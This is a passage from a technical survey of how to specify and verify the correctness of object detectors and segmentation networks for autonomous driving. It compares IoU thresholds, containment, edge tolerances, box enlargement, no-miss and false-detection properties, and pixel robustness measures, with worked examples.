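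Even where the formula applies, the box is only one source of error. MathWorks' *Visual Perception Using Monocular Camera* warns that roads that are not flat cause errors in distance, especially far from the vehicle. Camera tilt also causes errors. If the car's nose dips by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the horizon is about 9 pixels from its assumed position, which is more than the five pixels missing from the box.

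### Containment and limits on each edge

The most direct alternative to an IoU threshold is to require that the predicted box contain the true one. Cheng, Schuster and Burton, in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), define safe pedestrian detection in exactly this way. With the same letters as before, and with heights measured upwards from the horizon so that the true bottom edge is B = −50, containment means

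l ≤ L, r ≥ R, b ≤ B, t ≥ T

On an annotated image L, R, B and T are fixed numbers, so these are four linear inequalities, which are much easier to check than IoU. The method that Cohen and colleagues used on runways starts by computing a range for every edge, and it is then enough to compare one end of each range with a constant. For a complete verifier, the failure condition is that at least one edge falls short. If the tool does not accept "or", one can submit a separate query for each of the four edges. The inequalities stay linear if the detector outputs a centre and a height, because the bottom edge is the centre minus half the height. The verifier must still handle the sigmoids and exponentials in the decoding step, but it must also do so for IoU.

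Containment is too strict because a box that is one pixel short on one side fails, and too lenient because a box around the entire image passes for every pedestrian in it.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, soften the requirement with *intersection over ground truth*:

IoGT = I / G

IoGT is the share of the true box's area G that the predicted box covers. It equals 1 exactly when the predicted box contains the true one, and it does not penalize a box for being too large. Since G is constant, IoGT ≥ τ is equivalent to I ≥ τG, where I is the area of the intersection. This removes the division, but I is still the product of a width and a height. A threshold below 1 also brings back the original problem, because IoGT does not distinguish which part of the object is missing. A box that misses only the pedestrian's lower half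 has an IoGT of 0.5, as does one that misses only the left half.

It is better to give each edge its own tolerance in each direction. For the left edge this means

L − p ≤ l ≤ L + q

where p limits how much too large the box may be on that side and q how much too small. The other edges get similar limits. For the bottom edge, engineers can calculate the tolerances from an error in metres. If the planner can cope with a distance between 27 m and 33 m, the bottom edge must lie between 1,500 / 27 ≈ 55.6 and 1,500 / 33 ≈ 45.5 pixels below the horizon. The division uses only known numbers, so it happens before anyone runs the verifier. If the output Y is the height of the bottom edge above the horizon, the query needs a single line:

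```
(assert (or (< Y[0] -55.5) (> Y[0] -45.5)))
```

An IoU threshold would have to be 0.92 to enforce the same 33 m limit on its own. That threshold would reject a box that is two pixels too wide and otherwise perfect.

A tolerance in pixels, however, holds for only one distance and one camera. At 60 m the feet are only 25 pixels below the horizon, and an error of 2.3 pixels is enough to overestimate the distance by 10 per cent. Someone also has to decide how many metres of error the planner can tolerate, which isn't necessary when setting an IoU threshold.

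### Enlarging the box

Engineers who already have a proof about IoU can turn it into containment by enlarging every box before the planner sees it. Let w be the width of the predicted box, W the width of the true box and i the width they share. If IoU ≥ τ, the shared area is at least τ times the union, and the union is at least as large as the true box, so I ≥ τG. The shared rectangle cannot be taller than the true box, so it must be at least τ times as wide: i ≥ τW. The true box therefore sticks out of the predicted one, on the left and right together, by

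W − i ≤ i/τ − i = i × (1 − τ)/τ ≤ w × (1 − τ)/τ

Extending the predicted box on each side by (1 − τ)/τ of its width covers any part of the object that sticks out sideways, and the same holds for the height. At τ = 0.5 the extension is 100 per cent on every side, so the box becomes three times as wide and three times as tall. At τ = 0.9 the extension is 11 per cent.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved the same result in a different form. Working at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, they keep the centre of the box fixed and multiply its width and height by a factor k. They show that

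k = (2 − τ)/τ

always suffices and that no smaller factor does. An extension of (1 − τ)/τ on both sides multiplies the width by 1 + 2(1 − τ)/τ, which is the same k. The worst case is a prediction that covers only the left half of the true box. Its centre is too far left, so it has to grow by its full width on the right, and it grows just as much on the left, where nothing was missing.

The next table applies this to the pedestrian at 30 m. The last column gives the largest width factor that Schuster and colleagues found necessary for cars in an experiment.

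| IoU threshold τ | Farthest distance without enlargement | Extension per side | Distance from a perfect box after enlargement | Proved factor k | Largest measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 m | 100% | 14 m | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 45 m | 43% | 20 m | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| 0.8 | 39 m | 25% | 23 m | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 34 m | 11% | 27 m | 1.22 | 1.13 |

They trained YOLOv5s, a small detector, on images from the driving simulator CARLA. On those training images, they measured how much each car's predicted box had to grow to cover the annotated box. Most boxes hardly needed to grow. Among those with an IoU of at least 0.5, the average growth factor was 1.075 with a standard deviation of 0.118, far below the proved factor of 3.

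A smaller factor based on such statistics can leave part of an object uncovered. Schuster and colleagues list the average plus six standard deviations, which is 1.78 at τ = 0.5. But the largest factor in the same data is 2.26, about ten standard deviations above the average, so 1.78 would have left at least one of these cars partly uncovered. They note that, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, up to 2.78 per cent of cases could exceed six standard deviations. The proved factor covers the whole object as long as the IoU stays above τ. A verifier can establish that condition for the images in a perturbation set. On other images it remains an assumption, and it fails if the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is then no box to enlarge.

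The planner's own safety margin can replace part of the enlargement. Schuster and colleagues consider a margin of 0.5 m on each side for the largest car German law permits, by their figures. Measured along its diagonal, this car is 7.43 m wide, so the margin lowers the required factor at τ = 0.5 only from 3 to 2.87. The same margin helps much more with pedestrians. The inequality i ≥ τW implies that the true box extends beyond the predicted one by at most (1 − τ)W, which is 0.25 m for a person 0.5 m wide at τ = 0.5. If the distance is right, a margin of half a metre covers this without any enlargement. The margin does not compensate for the error in distance, which can be 39 m.

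The table's fourth column shows the drawback of enlargement. At τ = 0.5, a perfectly detected pedestrian at 30 m appears to be 14 m away, so the car may brake hard when it could have slowed down gently. Schuster and colleagues did not run a planner, so they do not report how often this would happen. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a box protruding towards the car can make it brake suddenly and be hit from behind. *Safety of Stereo Driver Assistance Systems* (2015) found the same trade-off without boxes: completely safe stereo systems give many unnecessary warnings unless engineers choose the camera parameters carefully.

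### The nearest point in three dimensions

Many driving systems use detectors that output boxes in three dimensions, with a position, a size and an orientation on the road. For these, containment in the image is not enough. A box twice as large and twice as far away looks exactly the same from the camera. Liao and colleagues therefore require two things of a prediction: it must cover the true object as seen from the car, and it must not be farther away. If v_P and v_G are the corners of the predicted and true boxes nearest to the car, seen from above, the second requirement is mainly

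‖v_P‖ ≤ ‖v_G‖

with the additional condition that the visible sides of the two boxes do not cross. The back of the object does not matter, so a predicted box may be too short. They acknowledge that a detector could satisfy all this by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would then never move, and they keep ordinary accuracy measures alongside their own for that reason.

Deng and colleagues, at Waymo and Google, measure the error in metres and give it a sign. Their *support distance* is the shortest distance from the object's surface to one of two lines through the car. One line runs along the direction of travel and gives the lateral distance. The other runs across it and gives the longitudinal distance. For each of them,

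error = true support distance − predicted support distance

A positive error means the predicted shape extends past the object towards the car, and a negative error means the shape leaves part of the object uncovered. A property can set a separate limit for each.

They used this to test whether IoU is informative about collisions. On recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, they collected cases in which the detector's box, the object's lidar points, or both overlapped an enlarged outline of the car. The mean IoU was almost the same when both overlapped the outline (0.903) as when only one did (0.904). The mean support distance error was only about five centimetres larger in the second case (0.162 m against 0.114 m).

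Deng and colleagues also found error in the annotated boxes. Because cars have rounded corners, even a perfect box is off by 0.059 m on average for objects within 5 m, compared with 0.107 m for the detector's boxes. A proof relative to annotated boxes cannot rule out the error in those annotations.

How hard the nearest point is to verify depends on the object's orientation. If the object faces straight along the road, its near side is at the centre's distance minus half the length, which is linear. If it is turned by an angle θ, the longitudinal distance of its nearest point is

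z − (length/2) × |cos θ| − (width/2) × |sin θ|

where z is the longitudinal distance of the centre and the whole box is ahead of the car. When θ is itself an output of the network, the verifier has to bound a sine, a cosine and two products, none of which is easier than IoU. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues attempt a proof over a perturbation set. They apply their criteria to the detector's outputs on datasets.

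Later work mostly uses such criteria to train and compare detectors. *EC-IoU* (2024) keeps the form of IoU but gives more weight to the parts of the true box that are closer to the car. Each point counts by

(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

so with α = 2, a point 8 m away in a box centred at 10 m counts about 1.6 times as much as the centre. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) scores how well a detector places the surfaces nearest to the car, either separately or as a penalty on ordinary overlap. For a verifier, the weighted version is worse than plain IoU, because the weighted area is an integral that has no simple formula in general.

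In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added the weighting to the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images. Over ten training runs with α = 4, the average collision rate on the nuScenes dataset fell from an already low 0.111 per cent to 0.078 per cent, even though the ordinary IoU of the network's boxes also fell slightly, from 43.97 to 43.51 per cent.

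The choice of criterion can also change which system looks better. In a test of detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones, adding the roadside sensor raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 per cent with lidar alone, when boxes were matched by ordinary IoU. Under the weighted IoU, nearly all of that advantage disappeared (55.1 against 55.8), because the combined system tended to place boxes slightly too far from the car. With lidar and cameras together, most of the advantage remained.

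### The case for IoU

Cohen and colleagues describe the stability of the box under plausible perturbations as a minimal requirement for some confidence in the system, and the IoU threshold as a necessary condition for it. They do not claim that it is sufficient. Taken literally, "necessary" is too strong for driving. The box two and a half times as wide as the pedestrian has an IoU of 0.4 and still gives the right distance, and the 379 vehicles on KITTI failed the IoU test without changing the decision. The claim is more defensible if needless braking also counts as a failure, because IoU limits errors in both directions. For the pedestrian at 30 m, an IoU of at least 0.9 keeps the distance between 27 and 34 m, while an IoU of at least 0.5 allows anything from 14 to 69 m.

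That two-sidedness is an advantage over containment and IoGT, which a detector can satisfy with enormous boxes. Liao and colleagues (2026) compared several detector scores with the collision rate in simulated driving. A general accuracy score and a score built from coverage and distance each had a correlation of 0.81 with collisions. The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.93, which supports combining the two kinds of measure.

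IoU is also the common measure. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) note that the standard benchmarks Pascal VOC and COCO use it. They propose a broader safety score, but argue that correct perception of a car's surroundings can't be guaranteed without an exact IoU. IoU is convenient for comparing verifiers because a threshold of 0.5 means the same for every camera, whereas the meaning of a five-pixel limit on the bottom edge depends on the camera's height, its focal length and the distance. For a particular car, those numbers are known, and limits on the edges relate more directly to the hazard and are easier to prove. These limits still don't establish whether an error is dangerous, since, as *EPSM* (2025) points out, even a deviation in metres cannot measure safety without information about the vehicle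 and the scene.

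## When is an object guaranteed to be detected?

Limits on the edges of a box only help if the detector outputs a box. If it misses the pedestrian at 30 m, the planner has nothing to enlarge and no bottom edge from which to compute a distance. A specification for driving therefore has to rule out misses first. For a real object with annotated box G and class c, the *no-miss property* is

for all x in S(x₀): some final box D of f(x) has IoU(D, G) ≥ τ and class c

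where "final" means that D is still on the list after NMS. Engineers can replace the IoU condition with separate limits for each edge and leave the rest as it is. They can also loosen the class condition, because a car should brake for a pedestrian even if the detector labels them a cyclist.

### Misdetection, misclassification and overdetection

Elboher and colleagues define three ways in which a small change to an image can defeat a detector. Suppose the image has n annotated boxes and the detector outputs k boxes. To be robust against each failure, the detector must meet these conditions under every permitted change:

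| Failure | Condition that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Misdetection | n ≤ k, and for every annotated box some output box has IoU > τ |
| Misclassification | n ≤ k, and for every annotated box some output box has IoU > τ and the right class |
| Overdetection | k ≤ n, and for every output box some annotated box has IoU > τ and the same class |

They then consider only one annotated box and one output box, because detecting several objects usually involves post-processing to reduce false positives. They leave formalizing this post-processing for future work.

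In this special case the conditions on the counts hold automatically, and checking for misclassification splits into two simpler queries, one on whether the box stays in place and one on whether the class stays correct. Elboher and colleagues run the two in turn, doubling the time limit each round, until one fails or both succeed. This split would not work with several boxes. One box might lie on the pedestrian but carry the label "car", while another carries the label "pedestrian" but lies on a tree. Both queries would then succeed, although no single box has both the right position and the right label.

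With one output box and one annotated box, overdetection is not a separate property, because IoU is symmetric. If the boxes don't match, the detector has both missed an object and reported one that isn't there. Elboher and colleagues conclude that overdetection is then the same as misdetection. By their formula it is the same as misclassification, since both include the class, but misdetection and misclassification are equivalent when there is only one class, such as "runway".

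The restriction also leaves out the false detection that matters most on a road. A network that always outputs exactly one box does so even on an empty road, where there is no annotated box to compare it with.

### One box for two pedestrians

The general definition of misdetection has a gap because it lets one box match two objects. Suppose two pedestrians of equal height stand close together, one covering columns 0 to 10 and the other columns 4 to 14. The detector outputs a single box of the same height, covering columns 2 to 12. The box's intersection with each pedestrian is 8 columns wide and their union is 12, so its IoU with each is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. At τ = 0.5, the box matches both pedestrians.

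The condition n ≤ k prevents this if the detector outputs only one box for the two pedestrians. If it also outputs a false box on a lamp post, there are two boxes and the detector passes, because the false box is counted in place of the missing one.

To close the gap, the property has to give each object its own box. For every image in S(x₀), there must be an assignment m of final boxes to annotated objects such that

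m(i) ≠ m(j) for any two different objects i and j
IoU(D_m(i), G_i) ≥ τ, and D_m(i) has the class of object i

How dangerous the gap is depends on the planner. While the two people stand together, braking for one box protects both. If the planner predicts one path per box, it has no path for the second person once the two walk apart.

Also requiring robustness against overdetection rules out the case of two pedestrians, because the box on the lamp post matches nobody. But the first two people can still share a box if a third person stands apart with two boxes on them. There are then three people and three boxes, and every person and every box has a match.

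The simpler form is often enough, and engineers can tell when it is from the annotations alone. If one box has an IoU of at least τ with two annotated boxes, then by the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, the annotated boxes must have an IoU of at least 2τ − 1 with each other. If they overlap less than that, no single box can match both. The two pedestrians above have an IoU of 6/14 ≈ 0.43, so they cannot share a box at any τ above 10/14 ≈ 0.71. This limit is exact, since a box from column 0 to column 14 has an IoU of 10/14 with each of them. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the test covers only people whose boxes do not overlap at all, and only if a match requires an IoU strictly above 0.5.

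Where boxes overlap more, a verifier would have to consider every assignment of boxes to people. For two people and the 845 candidate boxes of the contest's YOLOv2, there are 845 × 844, or about 713,000, assignments. It takes less computation to pick a different candidate for each person in advance and prove that both candidates stay accurate and are not removed by NMS. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the proof fails even if a third box could replace one of the chosen candidates.

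### Following a single candidate

The easiest version to check follows one candidate box from the raw output. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, use it for an underwater vehicle that looks for harbour walls in sonar images. For a chosen box b, they require that

score(b) ≥ threshold, and the original class of b scores higher than every other class

under two kinds of change. In the first, every pixel may vary by a share ε of its own value. In the second, randomly chosen rows of the image may become darker, which imitates the black lines that appear when waves lift the sonar out of the water.

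The property does not constrain b's position, so it would still hold if b moved to the other side of the image. It would also hold if NMS deleted b. But it fails if b's score drops too low and a neighbouring box detects the wall instead, even though the wall would still be on the final list. It is a stability property because it starts from boxes that the detector outputs on the unaltered image, so it does not cover walls that the detector missed there.

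Aubard and colleagues did not prove the property for any image, citing limited computing power. For the same reason, they attacked only the highest-scoring candidate. They searched for counterexamples with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the image step by step in the direction that harms the output most. If PGD found none within two minutes, they treated the property as satisfied.

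They then retrained the detector on the counterexamples, which raised the median noise level at which PGD succeeded from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of a pixel's value. The dark lines are completely black in the real recordings, but the original detector typically failed once the rows were about 5 per cent darker, and the retrained one failed at about 6 per cent.

The detector also missed more objects after it was retrained against the first kind of noise. The share it found fell from 82 to 54 per cent on clean recordings and from 74 to 53 per cent on stormy ones. The number of false detections on clean recordings fell from 76 to 15. Aubard and colleagues regard the retrained models as more reliable because they give fewer false alarms, but in a car this would not make up for the additional missed objects. Testing the property could not show these misses, because the test covers only the boxes that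 the detector outputs.

### Any candidate, or the best one

In the verification contest's YOLO benchmark, an object counts as detected if any candidate box still predicts it with enough confidence, even if non-maximum suppression (NMS) later deletes that box. The box that predicts the object may therefore change, and extra false boxes do not violate the specification.

The contest's file format makes it awkward to require more. A verifier searches for a failure, and "some box is good" fails only when every box is bad. Kaulen and colleagues describe the accepted queries as lists of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must hold together. If a box can be bad in only one way, such as having too low a score, one alternative with a condition per box is enough. If each box can be bad in two ways, because of its score or its position, ten boxes need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives. Adding layers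 that combine the conditions into one number avoids this but makes the network harder to bound.

The contest had two other detection benchmarks, whose perturbation sets differ greatly in size. CCTSDB, named after a collection of Chinese traffic signs, uses a network of about 100,000 parameters and lets only two numbers vary. The Collins Aerospace benchmark uses a network of 1.8 million parameters and lets 1.2 million inputs vary, one for each colour value in a 640 by 640 image. In 2025, all three detection benchmarks were in the contest's extended track, which takes benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants vote to include in the main track. Of the seven tools evaluated, only Alpha-Beta-CROWN and PyRAT reported taking part in the detection benchmarks.

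IoUCert, the method of Brückner and colleagues, requires the highest-scoring box to be correct. This improves on "any candidate" because NMS never deletes the highest-scoring box, so that box reaches the final list as long as its score is above the threshold. IoUCert's condition therefore implies the no-miss property for an image with one pedestrian, but not for an image with two, since only one of them can have the highest-scoring box.

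### Including non-maximum suppression

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) states the no-miss property for the final list and checks it on full-size detectors, but only for nearly every image in the perturbation set, not all of them. Liu and colleagues draw altered images at random from this set. They aim for a PAC guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − β, the detector finds the object in at least a share 1 − α of such images. They chose a probabilistic guarantee because the networks are so large. For a YOLO detector with 640 by 640 colour images, they estimate that even basic bound propagation, which computes ranges of possible values layer by layer, may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

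Their method first estimates how far each output can move. They run the network on 30,000 random versions of the image and record, for each output j, the largest deviation v_j from the clean output. Then they draw 5,000 new versions and find the smallest factor c for which every deviation stays within c × v_j. Each output now has a range, from its clean value minus c × v_j to its clean value plus c × v_j. A new random image will probably have all its outputs in these ranges at once. To guarantee this for a share 1 − α of images with confidence 1 − β, the number of new samples must be at least

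N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the three terms are 1,381.6, 2 and 1,059.7, so 2,444 samples are enough. The number of outputs does not appear in the formula because the samples are used to estimate only one number, c. If there were d numbers to estimate, the last two terms would be d times as large.

Next, Liu and colleagues examine NMS with common settings: a minimum score of 0.25, and an IoU of 0.45 from which two boxes of the same class count as duplicates. They look for a *safe* candidate, which has to meet two conditions for all outputs in the ranges:

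1. It has the right class, a score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the annotated box.
2. No box that could displace it has an IoU below τ with the annotated box.

If there is a safe candidate, the object is on the final list. Either the candidate survives, or a surviving box displaced it. In the second case, the second condition guarantees that the surviving box is also close enough to the object.

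For the two pedestrians, suppose τ = 0.5 and the network outputs candidate A, from column 1 to column 11, for the first pedestrian and candidate B, from column 4 to column 14, exactly on the second. A and B have an IoU of 7/13 ≈ 0.54, so NMS keeps only one of them. If B can score higher than A, NMS may discard A. B's IoU with the first pedestrian is only 0.43, so that pedestrian would then be missed even though the network had found them. A is therefore not safe, and unless another candidate is, the method does not certify the first pedestrian.

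Now suppose A always scores higher than B, so NMS deletes B, the perfect box for the second pedestrian. A also has an IoU of 0.54 with that pedestrian, which satisfies the second condition. The method therefore certifies both pedestrians, even though the final list contains only one box. Liu and colleagues check one annotated object at a time, so their property has the same gap as the general definition of misdetection.

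Gurobi, an optimization program, checks the two conditions in an average of 4.9 seconds per object. If it finds no safe candidate, it returns a combination of outputs for which the object would be lost. The network may never produce this combination, since the ranges treat all outputs as independent. A refinement step therefore uses random samples to estimate how far the combination is from the network's actual outputs. If the combination is far from them, the method removes the region around it and repeats the NMS check. Every repetition weakens the guarantee, so Liu and colleagues allow only one. If the check fails again, the method reports "unsafe", even though nobody has found an image on which the detector fails.

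With α and β just under 0.01 and one repetition, the result is a guarantee of 98 per cent with 98 per cent confidence, from 37,000 samples per object. Liu and colleagues applied it to eight detectors, medium and large versions of YOLOv3, v5, v8 and 11, on 100 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset with 527 annotated objects. The noise changed each colour value independently by at most one or two of the 255 brightness steps. To check the verdicts at τ = 0.5, they drew another million random versions for each object:

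| Range over the eight detectors | Noise up to 1 step | Noise up to 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found in all million versions | 354 to 390 | 344 to 379 |
| Share of these that the method certified | 94.8 to 97.3% | 85.2 to 93.9% |
| Share of certified objects found in all million versions | 98.6 to 100% | 98.8 to 100% |

The verdicts are thus rarely wrong and only moderately conservative. Depending on the detector and the noise, 26 to 35 per cent of the 527 objects failed the million-sample test. These presumably include some that the detector misses in the original photograph.

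### The same guarantee from 194 images

The guarantee requires neither the ranges nor the safe candidates. One can run the whole detector, including NMS, on random versions of the image and check whether it finds the object every time. If its true miss rate were above 2 per cent, it would pass n trials in a row with a probability below 0.98ⁿ, which falls under 2 per cent at n = 194. So 194 successes in a row establish a detection rate of at least 98 per cent with 98 per cent confidence. Liu and colleagues use 37,000 samples to establish the same thing.

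Plain sampling would reportedly need about 11.6 million samples to bound the IoU of all 25,200 candidate boxes separately and simultaneously. The no-miss property for one object needs only one number per image, the best IoU among the final boxes of the right class.

The extra work makes the test stricter in practice. A safe verdict covers every combination of outputs in the ranges, including those that never appeared in the samples, and nearly all certified objects passed a million further trials. But those trials are better evidence than the certificate, because a million successes in a row support a miss rate below about four in a million, with the same 98 per cent confidence. Drawing that many samples took only four to ten times as long as the certification method.

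In driving, a detector that processes 30 images a second with a miss rate of 2 per cent misses an object in about one image every 1.7 seconds, if the noise is independent from image to image.

### Random noise is not the worst case

More samples would still not turn this into a guarantee against every permitted change. Suppose, for simplicity, that a box's score were the sum of the image's 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 colour values, some counted positively and some negatively. If every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score falls by 1,228,800 ε. If every value moves at random between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel out, and the total change has a standard deviation of only 640 ε. The worst case is 1,920 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic number of random samples would come near it.

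The same effect appears in real detectors, though they are more complicated than a sum. Liu and colleagues compared their lower bounds on IoU with the IoU that PGD reached within the same noise limits. At τ = 0.5, the two differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also show a photograph in which a change too small to see makes the detector miss the objects. They limited the noise to two brightness steps because, with more noise, the detectors failed too easily to compare methods.

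Liu and colleagues defend the random version because camera noise is not a deliberate attack. They argue that high reliability under common noise is acceptable in practice, and that requiring robustness against every change often makes a network much less accurate. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but low sun, a dirty lens or fog changes many pixels in the same direction, so the changes do not cancel out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the assumed distribution of noise. They also tested one detector on 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise of up to one third or two thirds of a brightness step. Rounding the image to ordinary 8-bit values would remove a change of a third of a step.

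Brückner and colleagues showed that the worst case can be determined for a change with one dimension, such as brightness. For independent changes to a million values, current tools can support only statistical statements about a full-size detector. Whether a specification covers every change or nearly every change therefore depends as much on the available tools as on the hazard.

Certified defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene to hide an object, commonly cover one part of the image after another and run the detector on each version, so that at least one version has the patch covered. The cover may also hide part of the pedestrian, so the guarantee is often only that some box overlaps part of the person, or that the system raises an alarm. This guarantee holds for any patch of a given size, but it constrains the box's location only weakly. A box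 around the top 20 of the pedestrian's 57 pixel rows would satisfy it, yet estimating distance from that box's bottom edge would place a person 30 m away at more than 110 m.

### Boxes where there is nothing

A detector that outputs boxes everywhere misses very little, but a car that relies on it would keep braking for no reason and might be hit from behind. False detections therefore need a property of their own:

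for all x in S(x₀): every final box of f(x) has IoU ≥ τ with some annotated object

Liu and colleagues call a violation a *false appearance*. Their version ignores the class, and a separate property forbids boxes that lie on an object but carry the wrong label. Neither property forbids two boxes on the same pedestrian. Elboher and colleagues' condition k ≤ n limits duplicates only in total, so it can still hold when one person has two boxes and another has none.

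A detector that never outputs anything satisfies this property on every image, and one that marks everything avoids misses, so the two properties should be considered together. For example, retraining the sonar detector cut its false detections by four fifths, but it also stopped finding a third of the objects it had previously found.

NMS is much less of a problem here than for misses. It only deletes boxes, so if every candidate above the score threshold lies on a real object, every final box does too. Liu and colleagues therefore leave displacement out of this check. On an empty road, the property is simpler still because it only requires every candidate to score below the threshold, which is one inequality per box and involves no IoU. But this must hold for all 25,200 candidates, whereas the no-miss property needs only one good box, so the proof fails if the computed range of even a single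 score is too wide.

The experiments tested the property on ten photographs with one detector, YOLO11x, and three kinds of noise. The method certified 86 to 92 per cent of the cases that passed a million random trials, and none of those that failed.

The property is stricter than necessary for street scenes. It depends on complete annotations, because a correct box on a pedestrian the annotator overlooked counts as false. It also treats a box in the sky like a box in front of the car. Engineers could exempt boxes that are outside the car's path or too far away to trigger braking. For the camera in the example, a bottom edge less than 15 pixels below the horizon means a distance of more than 100 m, so the distance exemption adds only a comparison with a constant. A moderate threshold for τ is also enough here, because a loose box around a real pedestrian may give the wrong distance but still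 makes the car brake for that pedestrian.

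## What should stay the same in a segmented image?

A segmentation network outputs no boxes, so there is no need for NMS or for matching predictions with objects. A planner can find free space directly from the labels, because the car may drive where pixels are labeled "road". The hazard is that the network could give a pedestrian's pixels that label, and the planner would then treat the space the pedestrian occupies as free.

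The property that researchers usually check involves neither roads nor pedestrians. It requires only that a pixel keep its class. Let s_k(p) be the score of class k at pixel p, and let c be the class with the highest score on the unaltered image. Pixel p is stable if

for all x in S(x₀) and every class k ≠ c: s_c(p) − s_k(p) > 0

With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, this takes 18 comparisons per pixel, or about 37 million for the full camera frame.

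The differences between scores matter because scores often move together. Suppose that brightening the image raises the score for "person" from 4 to 6 and the score for "road" from 3 to 5. The difference is always 1, so the pixel is stable. A verifier that computes a separate range for each score can't prove this, because the ranges 4 to 6 and 3 to 5 overlap.

### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

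*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) sorts pixels into three groups. A pixel is *robust* if it keeps its clean-image label on every altered image, *non-robust* if it keeps that label on none, and *unknown* if it keeps it on only some.

By this definition, no pixel can be non-robust if the perturbation set contains the original image. Non-robust pixels can occur in some of the tests because even the mildest change in the set darkens the image a little, so the set excludes the original.

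The program computes a range for each class's score and labels a pixel "unknown" unless one range lies entirely above all the others. The label can mean that a pedestrian's pixel is classified as road on some images, which is a hazard, or that it never is but the ranges overlap, which only requires a tighter calculation. Hashemi and colleagues compute a joint region for all the scores, from which one could bound the differences between scores directly, but they reduce it to separate ranges before comparing classes.

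### One number for the whole image

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) were the first to verify the robustness of segmentation networks, in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. They had to extend existing methods to the layers that enlarge a network's small internal images back to full size. Their test images included M2NIST, where each image contains several handwritten digits. They found that networks could be accurate, more robust and easier to verify if they had few ReLU layers and shrank images by averaging neighboring values instead of taking the maximum.

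Later work reuses their three measures. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, a set of test problems from 2023, give the formulas:

robustness value = robust pixels / all pixels
robustness sensitivity = (non-robust + unknown pixels) / attacked pixels
robust IoU = average over the classes of the IoU between the reference labels and the verified labels

Pal and colleagues illustrate these measures with a 4 by 4 image that has three pixels of the digit 1 and thirteen of background. An attack darkens two pixels by one brightness step, and two background pixels change to class 7. The robustness value is 14/16 = 0.875 and the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1. The digit 1 keeps an IoU of 1, the background has 11/13 ≈ 0.85, and class 7, which should not be there, has 0. The average of the three, the robust IoU, is 0.62. The example misses both of the paper's thresholds, which are a robustness value of at least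 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8.

The formulas don't specify what a pixel's predicted class should be compared with. Pal and colleagues call a pixel robust if it keeps its *correct* class, which is a test of correctness, while Hashemi and colleagues compare its class with the one predicted on the clean image, which is a test of stability.

Another problem is that Pal and colleagues' VNN-LIB file asserts the desired labels and limits instead of the failure, so a verifier would search for an image on which the network behaves well. The robustness value is also not an output of the network, so a tool has to calculate it separately.

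The experiments made only very mild changes, darkening up to five pixels of a 28 by 28 digit image by one brightness step each. Over 100 images, the average robustness value stayed above 99.98 per cent, so only about one pixel in every ten images lost its guarantee.

### The Carvana benchmark

The 2022 verification contest included a segmentation problem with a threshold on the number of correct pixels. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a description of the problem by two engineers at the carmaker Chongqing Changan Automobile. The problem uses two simplified U-Nets, a common segmentation design that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. The networks separate cars from the background in photographs from the Carvana dataset, which has 16 pictures of each of 318 cars.

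Each image is 31 by 47 pixels, or 1,457 pixels. More than 1,314 of those pixels, about 90 per cent, must stay correctly labelled when every colour value changes by up to one or three brightness steps. Tools had five minutes per image.

The engineers built the counting into the network. It takes a reference mask as a fourth input channel, alongside the three colour channels, and outputs only the number of pixels where its prediction matches the mask. The property is then a single inequality on that number. The description calls the mask "model-produced", so it does not seem to be a human annotation. It can't be the network's own original prediction either, because the networks matched the mask on only about 99 per cent of the pixels in the selected images before any change to those images.

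The benchmark's stated purpose was to encourage tools that handle more practical networks. The engineers argued that people working on autonomous driving may care more about detection and segmentation than about classifying whole images, and called the benchmark a first step. They gave no safety reason for the 90 per cent threshold. It allows up to 142 wrong pixels, enough to fill an 11 by 12 block in an image only 31 pixels high.

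A robustness value of 90 per cent guarantees that at least 90 per cent of the pixels are correct on every image, but a network can meet that pixel count with a lower robustness value. Suppose a network gets a different pixel wrong in each third of a brightness range. None of the three pixels is robust, yet no image has more than one wrong pixel. The pixel count is therefore a weaker requirement, but it is harder to verify because the verifier has to track which pixels are wrong on the same image.

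### Twenty-two lost pedestrians

If 99 per cent of the camera's pixels must be stable, up to 20,736 may still change. This is enough to turn about 22 pedestrians the size of the one at 30 m into road, even if each filled the whole box of about 944 pixels. At 60 m a pedestrian covers a quarter of the area, so about 88 could be lost. If only 90 per cent of the pixels must be stable, as in the Carvana benchmark, about 220 could be lost at 30 m.

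Robustness sensitivity is no better when a change affects the whole image. A brightness shift changes all two million pixels, so failing to segment the pedestrian gives a sensitivity of only 0.0005.

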